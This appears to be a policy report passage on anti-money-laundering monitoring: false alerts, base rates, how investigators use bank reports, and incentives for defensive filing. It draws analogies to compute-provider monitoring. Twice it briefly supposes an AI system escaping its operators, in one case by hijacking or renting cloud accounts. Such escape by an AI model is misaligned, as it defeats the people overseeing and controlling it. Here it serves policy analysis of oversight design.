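Some false alerts result from neglect. Singapore's financial regulator found that many institutions had no schedule for reviewing their software's settings, and a specialist told Redhead about banks that had simply kept the factory settings. Yet even a well-adjusted system would produce mostly false alerts if laundering is rare enough. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability behind the precision formula given earlier, shows why. It is easiest to apply in terms of odds, the number of correct alerts for each false one. With *b* for the base rate and *f* for the statistical false positive rate, as before, and *d* for the detection rate (100 per cent minus the miss rate),

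odds that an alert is correct = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*d* / *f*].

The first bracket is the odds that a payment is laundering before the software examines it. The second is how many times more likely the software is to flag a laundering payment than an innocent one. A bank can improve this ratio by buying better software, but it has little control over the initial odds.

Nobody knows what share of bank payments launder money. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of the US Congress, roughly estimated it in *Technologies for Detecting Money Laundering* (1995). It divided estimates of the money laundered worldwide each year, $100 billion to $300 billion, by the roughly $500 trillion that moved through American wire systems. This gives 0.02 to 0.06 per cent of transfers, if all the laundered money passes through those systems once and in transfers of ordinary size. Launderers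 may send the same money several times or avoid American wires. Allowing for both, the office settled on 0.05 per cent, or one transfer in 2,000, and called the estimate "highly uncertain".

Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 500 are laundering. Its rule flags 80 per cent of the laundering payments and one in 1,000 of the innocent ones. It produces 400 correct alerts and, from the 999,500 innocent payments, about 1,000 false ones. Only about 29 per cent of the alerts are correct, even though the rule is 800 times more likely to flag a laundering payment than an innocent one.

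The table applies the same rule to a million payments at different base rates.

| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The top row is realistic for some kinds of fraud. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that 10 per cent of American health insurance claims contain some element of fraud, so if an insurer used this rule, few of its alerts would be false. If only one case in 10,000 were fraudulent, more than nine in ten of the alerts would be false.

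For half the alerts to be correct at a base rate of one in 2,000, the rule could flag only about one in 2,500 innocent payments. For nine in ten to be correct, it could flag only about one in 22,500. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar calculation for a less selective system, which classifies 95 per cent of both laundering and innocent transfers correctly. If 20 of 40,000 transfers are laundering, the system flags 19 of them and 1,999 innocent ones, so 99 per cent of its alerts are false. With 99 per cent accuracy, it would flag all 20 and about 400 innocent transfers, and 95 per cent of its alerts would still be false.

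Real monitoring software seems closer to the one-in-1,000 rule than to these two systems. Redhead estimates that fewer than 0.005 per cent of monitored transactions end in a report. If 2 per cent of alerts lead to reports, the software must flag fewer than one transaction in 400, and if 10 per cent do, fewer than one in 2,000. This inference is rough, because one alert can cover many transactions, but it suggests that even if 95 per cent of a bank's alerts are false, its software may flag well under 1 per cent of innocent payments. Judging the software by the 95 per cent figure without considering how rare laundering is would be a mistake known as base-rate neglect.

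A bank can make a rule more selective by adding conditions. Harbour Tile's bank could require that the incoming payment come from a new foreign sender, exceed $40,000, and leave through at least three transfers. Each condition would exclude some honest importers from the alerts, but the last would also let through any launderer who used only two transfers. Redhead thinks this difficulty is inherent in the task, because banks do not know for certain what laundering looks like in their data, and the evidence is often spread over several banks.

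### Why nobody can count the real errors

All the percentages from real banks are based on what bank employees decided. Measuring error would require knowing what the customers had actually done, and that information hardly exists for money laundering.

The Bank Policy Institute says that suspicious activity reports (SARs) "are not reflections of guilt". A conviction would be better evidence, but years often pass before an investigation ends, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, and the police may catch only the incompetent launderers. A bank that judged its software by convictions might therefore learn only how well it had detected incompetent launderers several years earlier.

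Closed alerts are no more reliable. Suppose Harbour Tile's owner had given the analyst a forged invoice that explained the $48,000. The analyst would have closed the alert, and the bank would have counted it as false. If an honest importer had lost the paperwork for a similar payment, the bank might have filed a SAR and counted that alert as correct.

A bank can also raise its apparent precision without improving its software, by reporting weaker cases. If it files SARs on 40 of 1,000 alerts, its apparent precision is 4 per cent. If it lowers its threshold and files on 100, the figure rises to 10 per cent. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, acknowledges in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that banks have gradually lowered their threshold for filing, partly to protect themselves from regulators. The group argues that the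 ratio of alerts to reports is a poor measure of effectiveness because it captures the quantity of reports but little about their usefulness.

Other kinds of financial monitoring have less of this problem. When a thief uses a customer's card, the customer will usually see the charge and complain, which gives the bank a confirmed case. When a payment appears to involve someone on a sanctions list, the bank can usually find out whether it does by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the median rate of true matches in sanctions screening was 0.00004 per cent, a figure based on checked identities. An investigator told Redhead that with laundering "you just don't know", because launderers "don't leave a calling card".

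Payments that the software never flagged are harder still to assess. According to the Wolfsberg Group, banks test for missed cases by lowering their thresholds slightly, for example by 10 per cent. Harbour Tile's bank flags accounts that pass on more than 90 per cent of a large payment within two days. It might lower that figure to 81 per cent and have analysts review the extra alerts. The analysts could then find a launderer who had forwarded 85 per cent within two days, but not one who had waited a week before forwarding everything.

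A random sample of unflagged payments would avoid that limitation, but it would have to be very large. In the example of a million payments, the rule misses 100 laundering payments among about 998,600 unflagged ones, so a sample of 10,000 would contain one on average. Analysts would then have to recognise it, even though it looked ordinary enough to escape the rule. The Wolfsberg Group suggests an easier source of evidence, the SARs that began with a tip from an employee rather than an alert. These reveal only the missed cases that somebody noticed.

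### How much does a false alert matter?

A system can produce mostly false alerts and still be worth running. An alert only prompts somebody to look, and if an analyst can dismiss a wrong one in a minute, a bank can easily handle 24 of them for each report it files. Precision after the review also matters more to investigators than precision before it. Suppose analysts pass on 80 per cent of the 400 correct alerts in the example and only 5 per cent of the 1,000 false ones. The bank then reports 320 laundering payments and 50 innocent ones, so 86 per cent of its reports are correct, but the review has also discarded 80 real cases. In the odds formula, the review has multiplied the odds by 16, which is possible only if the analysts have information that the software lacks, such as what the customer said the account was for.

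It is unclear how much time banks spend closing each alert. In its 2020 notice, FinCEN estimated that a bank spends 20 minutes considering whether a case merits a SAR, and another 25 minutes recording its reasons if it decides against filing. Those figures apply only to the minority of alerts that become cases. For the rest, FinCEN said it lacked the data to estimate the time. Closing 15 million alerts would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people, at one minute each, and a year's work for about 4,200 people at half an hour each.

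Speed may also make the review worse. According to Redhead, banks often have new graduates in low-wage countries review alerts first, and the work can become so routine that they grow less sensitive to signs of risk. One former investigator compared it to "drinking from a fire hose". If tired analysts passed on 50 per cent of the 400 correct alerts instead of 80 per cent, the bank would report 200 laundering payments instead of 320. It would record the other 200 correct alerts as false, and its software would appear less accurate.

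## What do investigators get from the reports?

American investigators routinely look up their suspects in the banks' reports, but few of their investigations begin with a report. Critics conclude that the reports uncover little crime, while the agencies that use them call them essential.

FinCEN counted 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs (reports on large cash transactions) in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. That is about 13,000 SARs and 59,000 CTRs a day.

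| Reports filed (millions) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARs | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| CTRs | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 21.5 |

SARs rose by about 12 per cent over the period and CTRs by about 4 per cent. Smaller categories, such as declarations of foreign accounts, bring the 2025 total to about 28.7 million.

### Alarm and archive

A report can be an alarm that leads investigators to a crime nobody was looking into. It can also be part of an archive that investigators search once they have a suspect, which is how the agent came across Harbour Tile's SAR.

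The SAR could have prompted an investigation of Harbour Tile within weeks of the filing if a SAR review team had picked it out. These teams include federal, state and local agencies and cover all 94 federal court districts. According to GAO's 2020 study, they meet monthly to read their district's SARs and choose cases to investigate.

An alarm has to be timely, and it has to be right fairly often because somebody must spend time on each one. An archive can contain millions of irrelevant reports without taking up much of investigators' time, since they see only those that match a search. It needs wide coverage, accurate names and long retention. Similarly, a compute provider would need a quick alarm to stop an AI system that had escaped its operators, while records of who rented which chips would help investigators reconstruct the escape afterwards.

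FBI officials told GAO that their software examines every report for possible new cases. Once a month, it also searches for reports that bear on open cases and emails the results to the agents in charge, so an agent may receive new information about a suspect without having searched for it.

### What the tax agency's figures show

The criminal branch of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), publishes unusually detailed figures. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) gives these for fiscal 2025:

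- Investigators searched the reports in 94 per cent of cases.
- In 88.6 per cent of new investigations, the main subject appeared in at least one report.
- Only 11.7 per cent of new investigations began with a report. Of those, 89.3 per cent began with a SAR and 9.2 per cent with a CTR.

The branch opened 2,792 investigations that year, according to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025*. About 327 of them therefore began with a report, including about 292 that began with a SAR and 30 that began with a CTR.

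In roughly 2,100 others, the main subject appeared in a report that had not started the investigation. The figures don't show why. Investigators may have overlooked a good lead, which would mean the report had failed as an alarm. But the report may have been unremarkable, such as a CTR on a shop that deposits its takings every week, or the bank may have filed it only after investigators asked for the customer's records. Neither of those would be a failure of the alarm.

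By IRS Criminal Investigation's own count, fewer than one in eight of its investigations began with BSA data. Its chief, Guy Ficco, nevertheless says in *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026) that the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right". The cases that do begin this way can still be valuable. The SAR review teams, which the branch leads or takes part in, seized assets worth $385.4 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

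### What the FBI's figures leave out

FinCEN states that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank reports in fiscal 2025. It also gives the share of active FBI investigations with a link to a SAR or CTR:

| FBI programme | Active investigations with a link |
|---|---|
| Organised crime and drugs | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% |
| Transnational organised crime | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 27.4% |
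| International terrorism | 15.1% |

Reports are evidently relevant well beyond money laundering. But FinCEN does not state how many of the investigations, or of the 5,957 arrests, began with a report. Because the FBI's software compares all the reports with its open cases, a link between a report and a case could mean that a SAR exposed the crime, or that a CTR confirmed the address of someone agents were about to arrest.

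### The Cato Institute's calculation

Anthony (2026) argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that the system doesn't work. The article appeared on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Bank Secrecy Act.

The 275 is an estimate of how many investigations began with a SAR at one agency, IRS Criminal Investigation, in fiscal 2025. The calculation starts with an estimated 2,631 investigations opened that year, based on an average of earlier years. It takes 11.7 per cent of those, which is 308, and then 89.3 per cent of the 308. The article describes the result as the number of investigations that began with any report, and compares it with all 28.7 million reports, three-quarters of which were CTRs.

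The article also misreads FinCEN's percentages. It says that 11.7 per cent of the tax agency's investigations began with SARs and 9.2 per cent with CTRs. In FinCEN's wording, 11.7 per cent is the share that began with a report of any kind, and 9.2 per cent is the CTRs' part of that share.

The actual total is 2,792 investigations, of which 327 began with a report of any kind. That is about a fifth more than 275, but still very small compared with 28.7 million. Treating one agency as the whole government is a more serious error, because 464 agencies can search the database and the FBI's number is unknown.

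The ratio of investigations to reports is also a poor measure of the reports' quality, because the number of investigators limits the number of investigations. IRS Criminal Investigation has roughly 2,000 special agents. Even if all 2,792 of its investigations had begun with a SAR, there would be only one investigation for every 1,700 SARs filed nationally. If banks filed twice as many SARs of the same quality, the ratio would halve.

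Anthony next supposes, generously, that reports prompted all 5,957 FBI arrests, and calculates a "success rate" of 0.02 per cent. This assumes that each success needs only one report. FinCEN gives annual awards for cases that made good use of reports. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 cases nominated in fiscal 2025, an average of 437 per case. The nominated cases are probably not typical, but they show that one case can draw on hundreds of reports, some presumably years old.

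### Could investigators ask the banks instead?

Anthony's better argument doesn't depend on the number 275. Governments justify compulsory reporting by saying that crimes would otherwise go unnoticed. If investigators mostly use the reports after they have noticed a crime, they could instead get a warrant for the bank's records. William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, recalled on a panel with Anthony that the FBI had once described the data as a good source of a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony compares this to a phone book.

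GAO asked law enforcement agencies a similar question about CTRs. An estimated 91 per cent said they could have used bank records instead, but only 51 per cent said they could have done so with similar efficiency. The agencies were judging their own convenience, and they have an interest in keeping the data.

An investigator who wants to ask a bank for records must know which bank to ask. In the United States, Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act partly solves this problem. An agency that reasonably suspects someone of money laundering or terrorism can ask FinCEN to send the name to financial institutions across the country, which search their records and report any match within two weeks. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each subject.

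This arrangement does much of what an archive would do, but the banks keep the records. It is slower than a database search and covers fewer crimes. A quarter of the agencies in GAO's survey could have used it in place of CTRs with similar efficiency, and another 41 per cent could have done so less efficiently. The arrangement resembles the record-keeping role that Heim and colleagues proposed for compute providers. Neither would alert investigators to someone they did not already suspect.

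### Conviction rates and satisfied users

The tax agency and FinCEN also cite conviction rates. Of the cases that IRS Criminal Investigation recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, 88.6 per cent had a report on the main subject, and the conviction rate in those cases was 98 per cent. The branch's overall conviction rate was lower, at 90 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 89 per cent in 2025, so the reports might seem to help convict people.

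Those figures are hard to reconcile. If 98 per cent of the cases with a report ended in conviction, the rate in the remaining ninth or so would have to be between about 19 and 28 per cent for the overall rate to be 89 or 90. More likely, the branch calculated the two rates differently, in which case the gap between them is not evidence about reports.

Conviction rates also have a selection problem, because they cover only cases strong enough to prosecute. Suppose agents look into 100 SARs and drop 90 for lack of evidence. If the other ten each lead to a prosecution and nine of those end in conviction, the conviction rate is 90 per cent, although only 9 per cent of the SARs led to a conviction. A SAR on the main subject of a case also does not show that the SAR mattered, since a person who moves large sums is likely to appear in one anyway.

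FinCEN's surveys of its users are weak evidence too. In fiscal 2025, 91 per cent of about 1,400 respondents found the data valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity, but low response rates may make the results less useful, according to a footnote. GAO found that only 8 to 10 per cent of database users replied to the surveys for 2018 to 2022. In a separate survey about FinCEN's analytical reports, the response rate was 2 to 3 per cent in the two years for which figures were available. The people who reply may be those who use the data most. FinCEN's contractor offered to test for this bias at an extra charge, but FinCEN did not buy the test.

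These surveys and the tax agency's 11.7 per cent could both be right, although Anthony sees a contradiction between them. In the surveys, 86 per cent of respondents said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination, and an investigator who opened one case in ten from a report would also say yes.

GAO's own survey for its 2020 study is better evidence. It covered 5,257 people at six federal agencies, and about 57 per cent replied. GAO estimated that 59 per cent of those who started investigations had used reports in doing so. That is far more than 11.7 per cent, but the question included following up a lead from elsewhere before formally opening a case. For example, an agent who checked a name from an informant's tip in the database could count as a user.

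Some people may also use reports without knowing it. A prosecutor may see a suspect's bank records but not the SAR that led investigators to them, because SARs are confidential. FBI agents may receive a lead without learning that software found it in a report. Surveys can therefore miss some of the reports' contributions as well as exaggerate others.

### Most cash reports stay unopened

Investigators use CTRs mainly as an archive. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search system to open or download only 5.4 per cent of the 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Even among reports filed in 2014, they had opened or downloaded only 7.6 per cent nine years later.

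Some agencies search their own copies of the data, and the 5.4 per cent figure excludes these searches. GAO could include them only for fiscal 2023, when agencies accessed about 4 million CTRs, less than 3 per cent of those filed over the decade. By contrast, FinCEN reported in 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60 per cent of SARs.

Access is an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the essential details in a list of search results without leaving any record of access. GAO found that agencies had accessed 52 per cent of the CTRs that named more than 50 parties, compared with about 2 per cent of all CTRs. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that these reports are better leads, because a report that names more parties will match more searches.

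The agencies value the reports even though they look at only a small share of them. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96 per cent had used currency transaction reports (CTRs) in the previous three years, and 47 per cent searched them as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution. Yet 64 per cent said they could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead with similar efficiency. The tax agency, the heaviest user of CTRs, told GAO that only about 35 of its cases a year began with a CTR in fiscal years 2020 to 2022.

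GAO calculated that if the $10,000 threshold for filing CTRs had kept up with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer of them every year since 2014. GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

The tax agency replies that small reports matter. According to IRS Criminal Investigation, the main subject appeared in a CTR for less than $20,000 in 46 per cent of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025. But FinCEN estimated for GAO's 2020 study that a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65 per cent of CTRs in 2018. When most CTRs are for less than $20,000, many suspects will appear in one even if small reports aren't especially informative. The agency would lose something from a higher threshold, but the 46 per cent figure doesn't show how much, because many of those suspects also appear in SARs or larger CTRs.

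### How many money launderers go to court?

Convictions would be a more direct measure of results than searches. According to GAO, federal prosecutors charged about 2,100 to 2,500 people a year under laws related to money laundering in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The number found guilty fell from 1,204 in 2018 to 819 in 2021, then rose to 971 in 2022. The decline began before the pandemic, and GAO's data do not explain it.

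These figures include defendants whose cases had nothing to do with a bank report, and they leave out many people whom reports helped to convict of other crimes, such as drug dealers charged only with trafficking. The federal task forces on organised crime and drugs said they used bank reports in 86 per cent of convictions in the investigations they closed in fiscal 2022. Only about 10 per cent of the defendants convicted in task force cases that year were guilty of a financial offence, so counting only laundering convictions would miss most of those cases.

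In fiscal 2022, courts sentenced 267 defendants in cases that the tax agency had begun because of a bank report. This is the closest figure to a measure of what the reports achieve when they start an investigation. GAO found no equivalent for the government as a whole. Each agency keeps its own case records, and two agencies that work on a case together may both count it. Four separate systems track seized assets. GAO recommended that the Justice Department develop a common method, and the department agreed.

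More than fifty years after the Bank Secrecy Act was passed, the US government still could not say how many convictions the reports had led to. A compute-monitoring scheme would have the same problem unless investigators recorded from the start which cases began with a report and how those cases ended. This record-keeping would be easier to arrange while only a few agencies were involved.

### What happens when the receiving agency falls behind?

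German investigators depend on the country's financial intelligence unit, part of the customs service, to analyse reports and pass on the important ones. Whistle-blowers once accused the unit of endangering lives because some reports had taken as long as six months to reach the authorities, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The delays affected police inquiries into payments with suspected links to terrorism. The unit had 165 full-time staff at the time.

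Banks sent Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) fewer reports in 2024 after guidance to submit only relevant ones, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto-Related Suspicious Activity Reports Jump 8% in Germany*. The unit still passed on about 8 per cent more analyses than the year before, according to its *Jahresbericht 2024*.

The pattern reversed in 2025. Reports rose by 41 per cent to 374,693, while the analyses sent to other authorities fell by 24 per cent to 67,024, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), a legal commentary on the unit's figures. The unit sent out 18 analyses for every 100 reports it received, down from 33 in 2024. The share of reports passed on may differ from these ratios, because one analysis can combine several reports.

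Boffa (2026), in *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*, links the fall to a sharper focus on risk. The unit gives the same explanation, saying that it now concentrates on complex cases, which need deeper analysis. That may be true, but a unit with too few analysts would also have to become more selective. We can't tell from the totals alone whether the unit made a deliberate choice or was short of staff.

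One German case shows that fraud can continue even after banks report their suspicions. A fraud ring charged the cards of more than 4.3 million people in 193 countries and caused losses of over €300 million. According to PayTechLaw, it operated for years despite several hundred suspicious activity reports. The unit's annual report does not explain how that was possible.

German prosecutors, unlike most American agencies, tell the country's financial intelligence unit what became of the cases it sent them. They sent 41,743 such notices in 2025. About 96 per cent concerned cases they had dropped, and 1,669 concerned indictments, judgments or other court decisions. The unit says its information often helps in investigations of the underlying crime even when the laundering case is dropped, but PayTechLaw found no solid data on how often.

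The unit can also block a payment before the money leaves. It did so in 106 cases in 2025, up from 50 the year before. The 106 cases covered €751.8 million, including €585 million in a single case. In 55 of them, the unit acted on information from foreign authorities.

### Starting with the victim

FinCEN's Rapid Response Program tries to recover stolen money after a victim reports the theft. In a typical case, a criminal impersonates a supplier by email and persuades a company to pay an invoice into the wrong account. The company tells law enforcement, which brings in FinCEN. FinCEN quickly passes the details to its counterpart in the country that received the money, so the authorities there can try to freeze it.

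In fiscal 2025, the programme took on 392 referrals involving $362.6 million, an average of about $925,000. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million, or half of the total, and $95.5 million of that went back to the victims, according to FinCEN. Half of the frozen money came from email fraud against businesses and another fifth from investment fraud.

The programme's recovery rate would be a misleading measure of what bank monitoring could achieve. In the programme's cases, somebody has already noticed and reported the theft, often while the money can still be recovered. The victim can also identify the fraudulent payment and the account that received it. Nobody has to pick out the payment from millions of others, as a bank's software must, or wait for a SAR that may arrive a month or two later.

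Money laundering seldom prompts a complaint from a victim, because the customer who makes the payment is usually part of the scheme. With misuse of compute, a complaint could depend on whose account is used. If an escaped AI system hijacked a company's cloud account, the company might notice the bill and call the provider, but there would be no victim to complain if the system rented its own account and paid on time.

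## Why do banks file so many reports?

A bank can be fined heavily for missing a launderer, while reporting an honest customer does it little harm. Banks therefore have a reason to report cases they don't really find suspicious, a practice known as defensive filing.

Suppose the analyst in the Harbour Tile case thinks the $48,000 was probably an ordinary payment for tiles. Filing a SAR would take an hour or two. The law shields the bank from lawsuits over the report, and the customer should never learn of it. If the analyst closes the alert instead and the police later arrest the owner for laundering, a bank examiner may ask why nobody reported the payment. An examiner is unlikely to question a report on an honest merchant. The bank also seldom hears what investigators did with its reports, so it gets little help in learning which ones are useful.

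Defensive filing may not explain all of the reports. Regulators now also require casinos and money transmitters to file them, and growth in fraud would increase the number even if filers reported only activity they suspected.

### The Bank of Boston case

American banks largely neglected their duty to report big cash transactions until February 1985. That month, Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks and was fined $500,000, a record at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*. The fine was about 0.04% of the unreported amount. The bank blamed a "systems failure", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank integrity*.

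Reporting then quadrupled, from 68,218 reports in January 1985 to more than 270,000 a month after the case became public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). The felony conviction and the publicity may have worried other banks more than the size of the fine. Larger penalties followed within a year, when Crocker National Bank paid $2.25 million over 7,877 transactions and Bank of America paid $4.75 million (Los Angeles Times, *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*). The rise in reports therefore reflects a year of enforcement as well as the first fine.

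These reports were CTRs, which banks file without having to judge whether a transaction is suspicious. Banks should probably have been filing most of the extra reports all along, so the episode is better evidence that penalties improve compliance than that they cause defensive filing. The government struggled to handle the extra reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* describes a major backlog of unprocessed reports at the tax agency between January 1985 and March 1986. The Treasury did not know how much investigators were using the reports.

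### The "crying wolf" model

With a SAR, the bank has to judge whether a case is suspicious, and a heavy penalty can distort that judgement. The economist Előd Takáts showed mathematically in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) how a fine can be too high as well as too low. The model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single payment that is either laundering or legitimate.

1. The bank decides whether to monitor the payment, at a cost *m*. If it does, it sees a strong or a weak signal. Laundering usually produces a strong signal and an honest payment a weak one, but there are exceptions both ways.
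2. The bank decides whether to report the payment, at a cost *c*. The government sees only whether there is a report, and cannot tell how strong the signal was.
3. The government investigates. It discovers the truth with probability *I*₁ if the bank reported the payment and *I*₀ if it did not.
4. If the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine *F*. A needless report brings no fine.

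The bank cannot prove afterwards that it saw only a weak signal, so it cannot use that as a defence. Let β₀ be the probability that a payment with a weak signal is laundering. If the bank stays silent about such a payment, it can expect to lose β₀ × *I*₀ × *F* on average. It will therefore report even weak cases once

β₀*I*₀*F* > *c*.

At that point the bank reports every payment, and the government learns as little as if the bank had reported none.

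The fine can also be too low to make monitoring worthwhile. With *b* for the base rate and *d* for the detection rate, as before, and *p* for the share of payments that give a strong signal, the fine must be at least

*F* = (*pc* + *m*) / (*bdI*₀).

The top line is the average cost per payment of monitoring everything and reporting the strong cases. The bottom line is the probability that doing so saves the bank from a fine.

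### A numerical case

In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 1,000 payments, ten of which are laundering, and its signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The signal is strong for nine laundering payments and 99 honest ones, and weak for the other laundering payment and 891 honest ones. The probability that a payment with a weak signal is laundering, β₀, is therefore 1 in 892.

Suppose monitoring costs $10 per payment and a report costs $100. The cost of a report is plausible because Takáts quotes a FinCEN estimate that each suspicious activity report takes half an hour to three hours' work. Suppose also that the government uncovers the truth about 1 per cent of unreported payments. In the model, the government investigates payments in proportion to their risk, so it would uncover the truth about 74 per cent of those that the bank reports on a strong signal.

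Not reporting a weak case then costs the bank *F*/89,200 on average, where *F* is the fine. That is more than the $100 cost of a report if the fine is above about $8.9 million. Under the lower formula, the fine only has to be above about $231,000.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 payments | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $26,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | 0.9 |
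| $231,000 to $8.9 million | Reports strong signals only | 108 | 6.7 |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 0.9 |

The government uncovers the truth about roughly 89 payments in each row. It catches seven times as many launderers in the middle row because it uses the reports to choose which payments to investigate. The bottom row is worse than having no fines, since the bank pays for monitoring and reporting that help nobody. With a fine between $26,000 and $231,000, the model has no stable outcome. If the bank stops monitoring, the government investigates unreported payments more often, which gives the bank a reason to resume. Once it does, the government investigates those payments less often and the threat of a fine fades.

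Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, including payments that nobody reported. A bank that doesn't report is then more likely to be fined, so a smaller fine gives it the same incentive to report. On this reasoning, the higher fines that followed the USA PATRIOT Act were a mistake.

Two of the model's simplifying assumptions may make over-reporting look more damaging than it is. A real SAR contains a written account of the case, so investigators can often tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. They also use old reports as an archive, where irrelevant ones do less harm than in a queue of leads. A third assumption is that a single missed case leads to a fine. Regulators officially penalise banks for poor procedures, but Takáts argues that in practice they judge the procedures by whether the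 bank reported transactions that later looked suspicious.

### Lower fines, safe harbours and a charge for reporting

Takáts proposes three remedies:

- **Lower fines**, which would bring the bank back into the middle row of the table.
- **A safe harbour**, meaning a period in which supervisors promise not to fine a bank that has been reporting well.
- **A charge for each report**, because every needless report makes the others less informative and the bank does not otherwise bear that cost.

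In the example, a $900 charge per report would raise the cost of a report to $1,000 and the upper limit on the fine to about $89 million. A bank facing a $20 million fine would switch from reporting everything to reporting only strong cases. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the charge is meant to change their behaviour, not to raise revenue.

The charge would also raise the lower limit on the fine from $231,000 to about $1.3 million. A $1 million fine would work well without the charge, but with the charge it would be too small to make monitoring worthwhile for banks. A regulator would therefore have to set the fine and the charge together, using quantities such as β₀ that nobody can measure well. American banks still pay no charge for filing reports.

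### Tests of over-reporting

Bank of Italy research provides some of the best evidence on whether pressure makes reports worse. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied how banks' reporting changed after the authorities inspected them. They compared the change at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps separate the effect of inspections from a general rise in reporting, which would affect both groups.

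Banks filed more reports after being inspected, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention. The increase included high-quality reports as well as poor ones. This contradicts the extreme version of the model, in which extra pressure produces only useless reports, but the average quality may still have fallen. If a bank files 100 reports, 20 of them good, and after an inspection files 200, 30 of them good, investigators gain ten good reports but have to sort through 170 poor ones instead of 80.

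Italy later moved from fixed rules to a risk-based approach, in which banks focus on the customers and transactions they consider most dangerous. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Type I, Type II Errors and Deterrence in Anti-Money Laundering*, examined whether this approach stopped useless reporting. Their theoretical model shows that a regime may have to choose between accuracy (fewer false reports and fewer missed cases) and deterring criminals. The Italian data confirmed this trade-off, and deterrence seemed to be the priority.

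The number of Italian reports has kept growing, reaching a record 162,000 in 2025, up 11.5 per cent in a year (Ursino, *That is why civil servants do not report possible offences*). Since 1 July 2026, Italian banks have had to substantiate their suspicions instead of reporting as a precaution. A person must also validate any anomaly that an algorithm flags (Cimmarusti, 2026, *Anti-money laundering, today new rules on reporting*).

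Takáts compared US figures on fines, reports and prosecutions. Fines and related payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions were trying to stay out of trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

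These figures fit the model but are a weak test of it. They cover less than a decade and have no comparison group, and the attacks of September 2001 changed investigators' priorities at the same time as banks' incentives. There is more direct evidence of defensive filing in FinCEN's warning and in the Wolfsberg Group's admission that banks lowered their filing threshold partly to protect themselves. Neither shows what share of reports is defensive.

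### Banks that report too little

Fear of fines does not always lead to over-reporting, even at the largest banks. In October 2026, the Treasury fined Bank of America $1.21 billion for failures that included not reporting more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. The penalty was about 24 cents per dollar of those transactions, compared with 0.04 cents in the Bank of Boston case.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) covers Bank of America's conduct from January 2018 to July 2025. The bank admitted to "willful" violations, but in this area of law the word also includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so the government did not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. More than $1 billion of the unreported transactions involved national security or other priority risks, including Chinese money-laundering networks, according to Newsroom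 America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026).

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of America fined US$1.2 billion by U.S. government* (2026), the Treasury said Bank of America had "prioritized its revenues" when it built its compliance programmes. It also said the bank had relied too much on inquiries from law enforcement and other institutions instead of its own controls. A report that follows an inquiry can add detail to an investigation, but investigators already suspect the customer. The bank replied that it had spent billions of dollars on technology and employed thousands of people to fight financial crime.

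Other cases support this. TD Bank admitted to serious failures in 2024. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). It was FinCEN's second penalty against the firm, after one of $14.5 million.

A bank can file needless reports and still miss payments it should report, because monitoring and reporting are separate tasks. Once the software produces an alert, an examiner can read the file, so filing a SAR is the safe choice. A payment that the software never checked leaves no such file, so a bank can save money by monitoring too little. Cutting fines across the board might reduce the needless reports, but it would also weaken the reason to monitor properly.

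### The guidance of October 2025

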